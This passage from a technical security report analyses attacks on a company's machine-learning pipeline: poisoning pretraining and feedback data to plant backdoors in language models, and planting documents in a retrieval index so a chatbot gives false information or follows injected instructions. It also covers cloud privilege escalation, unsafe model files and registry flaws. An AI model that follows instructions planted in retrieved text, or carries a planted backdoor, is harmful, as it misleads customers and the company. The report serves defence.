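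The percentage of corrupted data still matters for a cruder kind of damage, in which the model gets worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how badly models predict clean text after training on partly corrupted data. The relative worsening Δ roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean data reduces this damage by lowering ε, but gives little protection against a backdoor that depends on a fixed number of examples.

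An attacker also has to get documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a random web page would end up in a large language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

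The reference company has less of this accidental protection. It collects documents from chosen sites and suppliers, so an attacker who knows which ones can concentrate on them. The company may also filter the pages lightly because it chose their sources.

Whether larger models are more vulnerable is unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with each increase in model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models lost more of this preference during fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Both results can be right because the studies planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes.

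### How a customer's message becomes training data

Each step of the feedback loop makes a customer's message look more trustworthy. At F11 it is text from a stranger. At F12 it is a request that has passed the gateway's checks, which cover the account and the format but not whether the message is honest. At F14 the inference server writes it to S4 under the company's service identity. When P1 reads it at F15, it is a record from an internal store, and nothing shows that a member of the public wrote it unless someone has added a label.

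A team can easily miss this loop because only F11 crosses the line between the public and the company. The staff who run the chatbot may draw a diagram that ends at the logs, while the data scientists' diagram starts at data preparation, so F15 appears on neither. F15 may not exist at launch, because companies often keep logs to find faults and realize only after the security review that they would make good training examples. Weeks or months can also pass between a hostile message and a model being trained on it.

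The attacker's control over the result depends on what the company takes from S4. A fine-tuning example normally pairs a question with a good answer. The customer writes the question and gives the rating, but the company's model writes the answer, which makes it harder to plant a chosen behaviour. If the chatbot invites customers to type a better answer, they control both the question and the answer. Automatic processing can also multiply what they submit. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studied a safety filter whose retraining turned each submitted example into more than three training examples on average.

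The loop also spreads private data. Even if S4 is well protected, P1 copies conversations into S2, where the notebooks, the training pipeline and the inference server can all read them. A customer's address could then leak through a notebook whose owner never had access to S4.

### Documents planted in the search index

An attacker can plant a document in the search index in S2 and affect the model's answers without the model being trained on it. P1 collects the document from an outside source (F1) and adds it to the index (F3). When a customer asks about the document's subject, P5 retrieves it (F13) and puts it into the model's input. The document might contain a false phone number for the company's support line, or an instruction that the model follows as if it came from the company.

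One poisoned document can be enough here, because it only has to be among the passages P5 retrieves for a particular question. It takes effect as soon as P1 indexes it. It is also easier to remove than a backdoor, because staff can delete the entry and the next answer will no longer draw on it, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. But to find the entry, they need a log of which passages went into each answer.

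Hu and colleagues note that earlier attacks on agents' retrieval stores assume an attacker who can reach a later part of the system than the open web. That requirement does little to limit attackers in the reference design, because P1 indexes web pages, and anyone who can edit one of those pages can reach the index.

Customers may also be able to reach the index. If P1 indexes old conversations from S4, one customer's message can travel through F14, F15, F3 and F13 into another customer's answer, perhaps on the same day. A review that covers only the training data would miss this route. P1 should keep text from S4 out of the index unless a staff member has approved it.

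### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to give read and write access to separate identities. In the reference design, P5 can read S2 but not write to it, so an intruder in the inference server cannot alter the passages it retrieves. P1 is harder to restrict because it does several jobs. A team could split it into a collector that fetches documents and can only add to S1, a cleaner that turns S1 into S2 and has no internet connection, and a feedback job that alone can read S4. A hostile file that took over the cleaner could still damage S2, but could not read new conversations in S4 or send data out directly. The drawback is that the company must maintain three sets of permissions, and staff tracing a faulty document must search three logs.

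Wiz recommends keeping files shared with outsiders in a dedicated storage account. This would have limited Microsoft's exposure to files meant for the public, but Microsoft would have had to keep a second copy up to date. Wiz also recommends links that administrators can revoke centrally or that expire within seven days. A seven-day link suits a single delivery to a supplier but would break a public download page every week. Monitoring costs money because Azure charges for access logs by the volume of requests. To cancel a leaked link of the kind Microsoft used, an administrator has to change the account's key, which disables every other link signed with that key.

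Versioning and signing datasets protects against silent changes. P1 saves each release of the data as a new copy and never edits old ones. An approver then signs the release by computing a code from the data with a secret key, and P3 checks the code before training. The approver should be separate from P1, since an intruder in P1 could otherwise sign any data. Old releases take up storage and complicate deletion, because a conversation that a customer asks the company to erase may be in several of them. Signing also doesn't catch poisoned documents that arrived before the release was signed. But the old releases show which documents each model was trained on, so the company can remove a bad source and retrain.

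The team can guard against additions by putting a holding area between X1 and S1, where outside documents wait until someone or something has checked them. Checking where a document came from, what type of file it is and how many others arrived with it is fairly easy. Recognising poison from the text is much harder. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs as ordinary technical prose, and they point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. A holding area is therefore better at limiting how much any one source can add. That limit should be an absolute number, because 1% of a growing dataset soon allows hundreds of documents. An attacker with many sources can still get around it. The main drawback is delay, since a corrected product manual has to wait with everything else while the chatbot keeps giving customers the old advice.

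Feedback needs a separate review before it is used for training. At one minute per conversation, a person would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 of them, so most companies could check only a sample. If 250 of 100,000 conversations are poisoned and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation. The reviewer could still miss it, because a single poisoned message may look harmless. It is safer to use customers' ratings only to find the questions that the chatbot answers badly, and have staff write the new training examples. This keeps customers' words out of the training set, but the company has to pay the writers and will have fewer examples.

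## What goes wrong where notebooks and training jobs run?

Notebooks (P2) and the training pipeline (P3) exist to run code that the company's staff write. A filter that rejected code would make them useless, so their safety depends on what the code can reach. Both read the prepared data in S2, and P3 also writes to the model registry, S3. Hostile code can get in through a dishonest employee, a stolen login, a tampered library or a downloaded model file that runs code when loaded.

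### How the right to start a job grows

Suppose a data scientist may start training jobs but may not read the customer conversations in S4. If the job's service identity can read S4, the data scientist can read it too, in five steps:

1. The data scientist asks the cloud to start a job, naming the code to run and the identity to run it under.
2. The cloud checks that the data scientist may start jobs.
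3. The cloud starts a machine, attaches the identity to it and runs the code.
4. The code asks the metadata service for credentials and gets them, like any other program on the machine.
5. The code uses the credentials to copy S4. The storage service checks the job's permissions, not the data scientist's.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because a service uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. In step 2, the cloud should also check whether the data scientist may use that particular identity. AWS, which calls service identities "roles", makes this check through a permission named PassRole. The check achieves little if an administrator lets people pass any role. CraftedSignal's security advisory *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Privilege Escalation via PassRole* (2026) warns that someone with broad PassRole rights can start a SageMaker notebook or training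 job under a highly privileged role and so gain that role's powers.

AWS also makes the check only when someone assigns the role. Grzelak's *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* shows that, because of this, a user can stop an existing notebook machine, change its start-up script, and start it again. The new script then runs under a role that somebody else assigned earlier. Grzelak hesitates to call this a vulnerability and sees it more as a side effect of AWS's design, but advises treating the right to change start-up code as the right to run any code under the machine's role.

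Some services skip the check and attach their own identity to every job. Google Cloud creates and manages such identities and calls them service agents. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Eventarc PE to Service Agent with Pipelines* describes a case from December 2025 in Eventarc, a Google service that passes events between programs and is unrelated to machine learning. When someone creates an Eventarc pipeline, Google now checks whether that person may act as the pipeline's identity. It also stopped pipelines from obtaining credentials for the service agent. A provider can therefore fix this problem without withdrawing the feature.

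### ModeLeak

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform. The team attacked its own test project. Google Cloud uses projects to group a customer's resources and permissions.

The first attack needed only permission to create custom training jobs. The team supplied its own container image, so the job ran the team's code. Vertex AI ran this code in a separate project that Google manages, but under a service agent with wide permissions in the customer's project. With the agent's credentials, the team could list all service identities and access every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. It could also create storage buckets and read, write or delete any of them. In the reference design, the equivalent would be a data scientist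 in P2 gaining full control of all four stores.

The second attack started from a model package, which on Vertex AI names the container image that will run the model. The team exported a harmless model, replaced its image with one that contained hostile code, imported the model again and deployed it. This time the code inherited a read-only identity, but that identity could read the Google-managed project where Vertex AI kept the customer's deployed models. The team copied all of them, including the adapters that hold the results of fine-tuning a language model. Google's web console did not let customers export those language models, but the restriction did not affect code that could read the underlying storage.

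Unit 42 and SC Media report that Google fixed both issues, but neither describes the changes. Google may have reduced the identities' permissions or only closed the two routes to them. Later research suggests that at least one of the identities kept broad permissions.

### Default identities since ModeLeak

In 2025 Orca Security examined Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's equivalent of SageMaker, and Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* covered the roles that AWS creates by default. Two teams returned to Vertex AI in 2026. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) covered Vertex AI's version of Ray, a framework for running programs on many machines, and its Agent Engine, which hosts AI agents. Unit 42's *Double Agents* also covered the Agent Engine. All these researchers work for companies that sell cloud-security products, but the providers accepted that the reported behaviour was real and mainly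 disputed whether it was a flaw.

| Service | Starting point | What the code could then reach | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning (Orca Security) | Write access to the linked storage | Whatever the machine's identity, or the person who created the machine, could reach | Called it intended, but changed how jobs load code |
| SageMaker quick setup (Aqua Security) | Code in a notebook or a hostile model | Every storage bucket in the account, to read and write | Narrowed the default role |
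| Ray on Vertex AI (Shparaga and Hasson) | A read-only "Viewer" role | Buckets, logs and BigQuery, to read and write | Called it "working as intended" |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine (Shparaga and Hasson; Unit 42) | The right to update or deploy an agent | Chat sessions, agents' memories and every bucket in the project, to read | Revised its documentation and recommended custom identities |

Ray on Vertex AI used the same service agent that Unit 42 had inherited through a custom job 14 months earlier. A user with the Viewer role could open an administrator session on the main machine of a Ray cluster and obtain the agent's credentials from there. The credentials' limited scope prevented the user from managing other identities. The user could still change data, even though the Viewer role directly allowed only viewing.

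Write access to every bucket is dangerous because cloud services keep code in buckets as well as data. In Aqua Security's demonstration, a malicious model loaded into SageMaker altered the scripts of AWS Glue, a data-preparation service. The next Glue job would then run the attacker's code under Glue's role. Other buckets hold templates that administrators use to build cloud systems, so an attacker who altered a template could eventually gain control of the whole account. AWS has since limited SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup. It emailed affected customers that they had to narrow their existing roles themselves, so older SageMaker installations may still have the broad role.

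Azure Machine Learning had a similar weakness. It kept the scripts for each pipeline step in a linked storage account, and anyone who could write to that storage could change what the next scheduled job did. By default, code on the job's machine could also act as the person who had created the machine. Orca Security's researcher, who had created the machine from an account that owned the whole Azure subscription, used a job to make a low-privilege account an owner too. Microsoft replied that it treats access to this storage as equivalent to access to the machine. Even so, scheduled jobs now run from a saved copy of the code, and Microsoft has promised that in a future version, code will no longer be able to act as the machine's creator by default.

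Providers treat some privilege escalation as a vulnerability. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a 2025 flaw in Azure's machine-learning compute service that has a CVE number. A default identity that its provider considers intended may have no CVE number, so a team has to look up which identity each managed service attaches and read its permissions.

Aqua Security explains that developers of open-source tools often grant broad access so that nothing breaks and users don't have to select individual storage buckets. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* notes that the quick setup's default role gives access beyond storage, to Glue and to Lambda, which runs small programs on demand.

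In the reference design, broad default permissions on P3 would undo much of the separation between the data stores. Even if access to S4 is otherwise limited to one data-preparation job, a P3 identity that can read every bucket exposes S4 to anyone who can send code along F7. The team should also treat P3's permissions as available to P2, because a notebook user can indirectly write to the model registry even with the narrow identity in the parts table.

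### Ray's missing login

Ray is open-source software that spreads Python programs over a cluster, a group of machines that work together. A company could build P3 on it. Users submit jobs through a web interface. Until November 2025, Ray had no login of its own for that interface, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any code on the cluster.

Security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four but rejected the fifth, the missing login. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, and that a bug that lets someone run code gives them nothing new if they can already reach the interface. Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told operators to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. It also feared that a built-in login would become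 a "facade of security" that users trusted too much, but it accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add one later.

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed clusters since at least September 2023. Most of the compromised clusters it identified were mining cryptocurrency or gave attackers remote control. Many also held database passwords, cloud credentials or keys for services such as OpenAI and Stripe.

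Oligo Security bases its case against Anyscale on how people used Ray in practice. Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, encouraged users to make the dashboard accept connections from any network. Ready-made deployment templates did the same. Many scanning tools also ignored the vulnerability because it was labeled "disputed", so companies that relied on those tools got no warning.

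The size of this first campaign is uncertain. Oligo Security described thousands of compromised servers, while Censys, which scans the internet, counted 315 affected hosts on 28 March in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). Part of the gap may come from what each company counted. Oligo also mentioned hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, and an internet scan may detect only one machine per cluster.

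In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign and reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some of those servers were decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers had confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to spread their code to every machine in a cluster. They limited their mining to about 60% of the available processors so operators would be less likely to notice.

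Three days after that report, Anyscale announced a login for Ray in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), which described it as a missing layer. Users and machines use a shared secret string, called a token, to prove that they belong to the cluster. The first version, Ray 2.52.0, left the login off unless the operator enabled it, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* listed that default as a separate vulnerability. According to Ray's token guide, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, still had the "disputed" label in August 2026.

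The attackers in both campaigns submitted jobs without credentials, so a login enabled by default would have blocked that route, which supports the researchers' position. But Anyscale was right that a login would leave much unprotected. Ray's *Security* still tells operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster, because Ray doesn't separate jobs within a cluster from each other. The shared token also never expires and doesn't limit what its holder can do.

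A team can settle the question for its own system by drawing a trust boundary around the P3 cluster and naming the control that enforces it on F7. If the diagram is labeled only "trusted network", readers can't tell whether a firewall rule exists or whether another machine inside the company, such as P5, can also submit jobs.

### What a container separates

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, so jobs in separate containers normally can't see each other. They still share the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Training jobs usually need graphics processors (GPUs), which a container can use only with help from software on the host machine.

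NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides that help. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reported that this helper accepted settings from the container's image. A hostile image could use those settings to make the helper run the attacker's code and take over the machine. The design mistake was that a privileged program outside the container trusted data from inside it.

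NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. The Hacker News (2025) reports Wiz's estimate that it affected 37% of cloud environments. The danger was greatest at providers that run different customers' containers on the same GPU machines, because one customer could have read or altered the data and models of all the others. A company that runs only its own containers could still be attacked if it started a malicious image from a public source. Keeping the machine off the internet would not help, because the malicious code is already inside the image.

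Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends at least one stronger layer, such as virtual machines. The table compares containers with two stronger boundaries.

| Boundary | What it separates | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes and view of the network | The kernel, the GPU driver and the machine's service identity |
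| Virtual machine | The whole operating system | Physical hardware, and a service identity attached to several machines |
| Separate cloud project or account | Buckets, identities and permissions | Anything that someone has deliberately opened to the other project |

A virtual machine would not have prevented the model theft in ModeLeak, because the hostile code's service identity already had permission to read the other models. The code could read them without taking over its host. A team therefore has to check what each identity can access, separately from how well machines are isolated.

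### What safer jobs cost researchers

The most useful remedy is to give each kind of job its own identity with only the access it needs. On Google Cloud, this means replacing the default service agent with an account the customer creates, wherever the service allows it, as Google recommends for the Agent Engine. Someone has to work out in advance which data stores each job will use. A researcher who tries another dataset on a Friday evening gets a permission error and may have to wait until Monday for an administrator. Ready-made identities for common kinds of job can shorten the wait.

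The company should also limit which identities each person may assign and who may change start-up scripts. Monitoring can catch some mistakes. For example, Elastic's detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* raises an alert when someone starts a job under a role they have not used in the past seven days. It would also raise one for a researcher returning from a two-week holiday, so staff have to check false alarms.

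Training jobs should have read-only access to training data. A hostile job in P3 then cannot poison the data for later jobs or alter the passages that P5 retrieves for customers, although it can still copy what it reads. But researchers can no longer correct errors in the data as they find them. They have to save a corrected copy in a scratch store and ask the owners of P1 to adopt the change, which leads to duplicate datasets and confusion about which one is current. The code for scheduled jobs needs its own store, which people who can edit data cannot edit.

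Removing the direct path from notebooks to production takes more work. In the reference design, notebook code can affect the production model through F7 to F10. The only barrier is the approval status in the registry, and an approver who looks at test scores may never see the code. The company could run two training pipelines. An experimental pipeline would accept notebook code but could write only to the scratch store, while a release pipeline would run only reviewed code and write to S3. Unit 42 recommends separating development from production, and the two pipelines should be in different cloud projects because a default identity often covers a whole project.

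With this arrangement, a researcher who has trained a promising model must wait for a code review and then train it again in the release pipeline. This may take only a few hours for a small fine-tuning job, but it can double the computing bill for a large one. Copying the finished model into production would avoid the second run, but it would also bring in the output of unreviewed code.

Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder for hostile code to fetch more software or send data away. The attackers in the second Ray campaign downloaded their programs from GitLab and later GitHub, and compromised machines checked for updates every 15 minutes. If the compromised job could have reached only S2 and S3, the attack would have failed at the first download. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have been enough, since many companies allow access to GitHub. It is safer to replace direct downloads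 from outside, including F6, with an internal mirror that stores approved libraries and models. This would slow researchers, who often install new libraries and would have to wait for each one to be approved. The outbound rules also need to cover the cloud provider's own storage addresses, or a job could copy S2 into an attacker's bucket on the same cloud.

Stronger isolation is worth the drawbacks when the code or the model comes from outside the company. The company could run reviewed code in ordinary containers and everything else in virtual machines, with separate Ray clusters for jobs that must not affect each other. Virtual machines take longer to start, and with separate clusters, expensive GPUs can sit idle in one while researchers wait for another.

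Researchers are more likely to keep these protections if they don't have to set them up. According to Red Hat, its OpenShift AI 3.0 platform automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster a user creates. Researchers who have never read Ray's security guidance still get a closed cluster, though they can't connect to it directly from just any other machine on the network.

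## What goes wrong in model registries and with models from outside?

The deployment job (P4) doesn't evaluate the models it takes from the registry (S3). It looks for a version with the status "approved", copies the file to the inference server (P5) and puts it into service. Anyone who can set that status, or change the approved file, can control what customers hear without touching P4, P5 or the gateway.

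A registry entry is a label in a database and a file in a bucket, often protected by different permissions. A company may let only two senior engineers approve models but allow every training job to write to the bucket. If the label points to the file's location, an attacker can wait for approval and then swap the file, and P4 will deploy the replacement. The label should instead contain the file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes when they change. P4 can then compute the hash again and reject a file that doesn't match.

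An attacker may also be able to swap a model on its way into the registry. VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* describes a flaw that Unit 42 found in Google's programming library for Vertex AI. The library uploaded models to a bucket with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. Bucket names are unique across all Google Cloud customers, so an attacker with no access to the victim's project could claim the name first, receive the model and replace it with one that ran hostile code in the victim's serving environment. Google released a permanent fix in April 2026. The equivalent in the reference design is F8, which a team could easily leave unchecked because the company owns both ends.

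### Model files that run code

The Vertex AI attack also depended on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so hostile code in the file runs as soon as a program loads it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses pickle because it lets researchers save complicated objects without designing a file format for each one.

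Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores only the model's numbers with their names, types and dimensions. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. This removes the main danger of pickle, but a backdoor that an attacker trained into a model, for instance through poisoned data, survives conversion to safetensors because it is part of the numbers.

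The other files that come with a model can be dangerous too. On Hugging Face, a model is a folder that also contains a configuration file and sometimes Python code. The company's Transformers library loads these folders. Its "trust_remote_code" setting is off by default, which is supposed to stop the library from running code that comes with a model.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a hostile configuration file could get around this setting. The library copied every field from the downloaded file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of those fields could name a package of fast code for graphics processors, which the library would download from any account on the hub and run. The library removed this field when it saved a configuration file, but not when it loaded a downloaded one.

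INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the entry for this flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code only as far back as 4.56.0. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions in roughly six months, but the attack also needed an optional package called kernels, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Neither figure counts users, but the smaller one is a better guide to how many systems were exposed.

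Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, and INCIBE's entry followed on 24 May. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads. GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a related flaw. For one type of model, the library read "trust_remote_code" from the downloaded configuration file, so a malicious model's file could enable the permission that the user had refused.

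Attackers don't always need a flaw this subtle. Pluto Security points to a malicious Hugging Face repository that had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Its script stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys, although victims had to run it themselves.

A rule that allows only safetensors and keeps remote code off is therefore useful but not enough. The company should also load each outside model for the first time in a separate import job, between X2 and P3, whose identity can only write to a holding store. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the import job can convert it. Conversion requires loading the file, so any hostile code in it will run and could tamper with the converted weights. The job should run on a disposable machine with no other credentials. Models that need custom code will have to wait until someone has reviewed that code.

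### How flagged models spread

Model hubs scan for dangerous files and publish warnings, but developers may use the flagged models anyway. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database of scan results. The study calls a model vulnerable if the database lists one of three threats: code that runs when a program loads the file, a hidden change to the model's structure that produces manipulated answers, or an unsafe operation that runs while the model is in use.

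A flag doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. The model with the most references in the study (976) is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for testing software.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 further models |
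| Public apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models had no reference on GitHub, so the exposure comes from a minority that developers reuse often. One of these, a sentiment classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, appears in 449 repositories and 82 public apps. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which use safetensors. The packages are mostly container images, which can bring in flagged models along with other software.

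The study gives weaker evidence that the danger itself passes from model to model. Only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned versions were themselves flagged. That may be an undercount, because nobody had scanned most of the classifier's descendants.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, to see how developers loaded the models. Developers usually passed the model's name straight to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some code loaded the model only under certain conditions, such as when no saved copy existed. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its hash was correct.

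The researchers then compared the loading code with the specific warning for each model. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that the weakness could affect:

- 272 used functions that the study classes as having no safeguard against code in the file.
- 261 switched an available safeguard off or left it unspecified.
- 20 loaded Keras or TensorFlow models with unsafe operations.

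In another 48 places, developers had explicitly allowed remote code.

The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked most code in pickle files by default, so a developer who doesn't set this safeguard may still be protected. A reference in code also doesn't show that anyone ran the program. But the search missed private code and model names that a program assembles while running. The study measured possible exposure and did not confirm any attacks.

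Many frameworks have different loading functions but rely on the same few functions to download models from Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues propose that these download functions warn users, or require approval, before fetching a flagged model. The reference company's import job could do this without waiting for the libraries to change. A clean scan shouldn't count as proof of safety, though, because earlier research they cite found ways to hide hostile code from scanners.

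### Model names that change hands

Developers usually request a model by the publisher's name and the model's name, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Code that still used that address would then download the new model.

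If the publisher deletes its account, programs that download the model stop working, which alerts their owners. The danger is harder to notice after a company takeover. The old publisher transfers its models to the new owner, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so programs keep working. If someone then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model replaces the redirect, and users see no interruption that would prompt them to check.

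Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Unit 42, tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered a catalogue of Hugging Face models that Google had verified as deployable, including some whose publishers no longer existed. They registered one of these publishers' names, uploaded a model containing code and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them remote access, with limited permissions, to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the deployed endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to names an attacker could claim.

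They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects users of that catalogue but not a training job that contacts Hugging Face directly, as P3 does through F6.

The simplest remedy is to request an exact revision of a model. Each revision has an identifier computed from its contents, so if an attacker takes over the name and tries to supply a different model under the old identifier, the download fails. The company then won't receive improvements automatically and must keep its own copy in case the original disappears. An internal copy also helps if an attacker breaks into the hub. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to The Record, but customers who downloaded models directly had to rely on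 that finding.

### The MLflow attacks of August 2026

MLflow is an open-source program that can serve as both an experiment tracker and a model registry. The reference design draws S3 as a store with no identity of its own, but MLflow is a server that accepts requests and, on a cloud machine, can obtain credentials. A team that uses MLflow should therefore draw S3 as a process with a store behind it, and the three tests for a hotspot then apply to the registry directly.

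The MLflow server can send a webhook, an automatic message to another program, when something changes in the registry. Users choose the address and can send a test message. MLflow checked that the address wasn't an internal one, but according to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, it didn't repeat the check if that address redirected the message elsewhere. An outsider could use a redirect to make the server contact the cloud's metadata service, and then read the reply.

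This is server-side request forgery, and it worked because MLflow did not check where an approved address led. The metadata service accepted the request because it came from the right machine. MLflow then returned the reply, which could contain the machine's credentials, to whoever had asked for the test.

SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the default server offered this function without a login. Rapid7 (2026) adds that the flaw doesn't bypass MLflow's login if an administrator has turned it on. Rapid7 lists the affected versions as 3.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.15.0, whereas SecurityWeek quotes the security company watchTowr as saying that all versions before 3.15.0 are affected.

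A company that waited for a CVE number before starting to patch MLflow would probably have been too late. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) reports that the flaw was disclosed on 2 August and received a CVE number on 17 August, with attacks following within hours of the number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August.

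It is much less clear what attackers reached with the stolen credentials. WatchTowr saw attackers trying to extract credentials from its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, and said attackers were stealing credentials and secrets. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* also warns of account compromise. But neither SecurityWeek nor Cyber Daily names a victim or describes a particular company's losses. Cyber Daily quotes an engineer's worst case, in which a highly privileged identity gives attackers access to sensitive data, storage, other workloads and the tools that manage the cloud account.

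In the reference design, an attacker who controlled an identity with write access to S3 alone could replace an approved model, and P4 would deliver the replacement to customers.

OSV lists a similar, earlier flaw in the same MLflow webhook feature as the August one. The server accepted any address from a logged-in user without checking it. SecurityWeek reports that version 3.10.0 added a protection, which the later attackers bypassed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4035* describes another flaw that let users make the server send its own secrets, such as AWS keys, to an address of their choice. Companies should expect more flaws, so besides fixing each one, they need a design that limits the damage from the next.

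### Limiting the damage with the flaw still present

A team could have made several choices before installing MLflow that would have helped even if nobody had known about the flaw.

| Design choice | What the attacker could still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require a login and allow connections only from staff, P3 and P4 | Attack from a stolen account or a compromised job | Accounts and network rules to maintain |
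| Require a session before the metadata service gives out credentials | Reach other internal addresses | Older software may stop working |
| Send webhooks from a separate machine with no service identity | Reach other internal addresses, but find no credentials there | Another machine to run |
| Limit the registry's identity to S3 | Copy or replace models | Permissions to maintain |
| Make P4 check a signature that the registry cannot create | Copy models, or delete them and interrupt deployment | A signing step for every release |

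The first choice would have kept strangers out. The session requirement would probably have protected the credentials too, because opening a session takes a special request. The attacker controlled where the server's message went but, as far as the official record shows, could not make the server send that request. The company could have made both choices without knowing which part of MLflow is faulty.

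Limiting the permissions of the registry's identity is standard advice, and it would have kept the attacker out of S1, S2 and S4. It can't protect the models, though, because a registry that stores model files needs permission to write them. Once the credentials are stolen, only the signature check prevents P4 from deploying a replaced model. The company could also let P3 write model files directly to the bucket and give the MLflow server read-only access, but it would then have to manage file permissions outside MLflow.

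### Signatures and provenance records

To sign a model, a program computes the hash of every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files haven't changed and that the holder of the private key signed them. The signature should cover the configuration and any code as well as the weights, since attackers could exploit the Transformers flaw through the configuration file alone.

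People can lose long-lived private keys, and attackers can steal them. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, can replace them with short-lived ones. The signer logs in with an existing account, which may belong to a person or an automated job. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. Whoever checks the model then verifies the files, the signer's account and the time of signing. The log doesn't contain the model, but it can reveal who signed something and when, so some companies run a private version.

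A provenance record lists the inputs and process used to make a model file, which a signature alone doesn't show. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records and for how well the system that produces them resists tampering. Its first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third requires stronger isolation, so that one build job can't influence another or access the signing key.

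For a model from P3, the record should list the hashes of the public model, the training data, the code and the container image. The platform that runs the job has to write and sign the record, because hostile code in the job could otherwise falsify it to make its output look safe.

Signatures help only if something checks them at the right time:

1. The import job checks the publisher's signature before it loads a model from X2.
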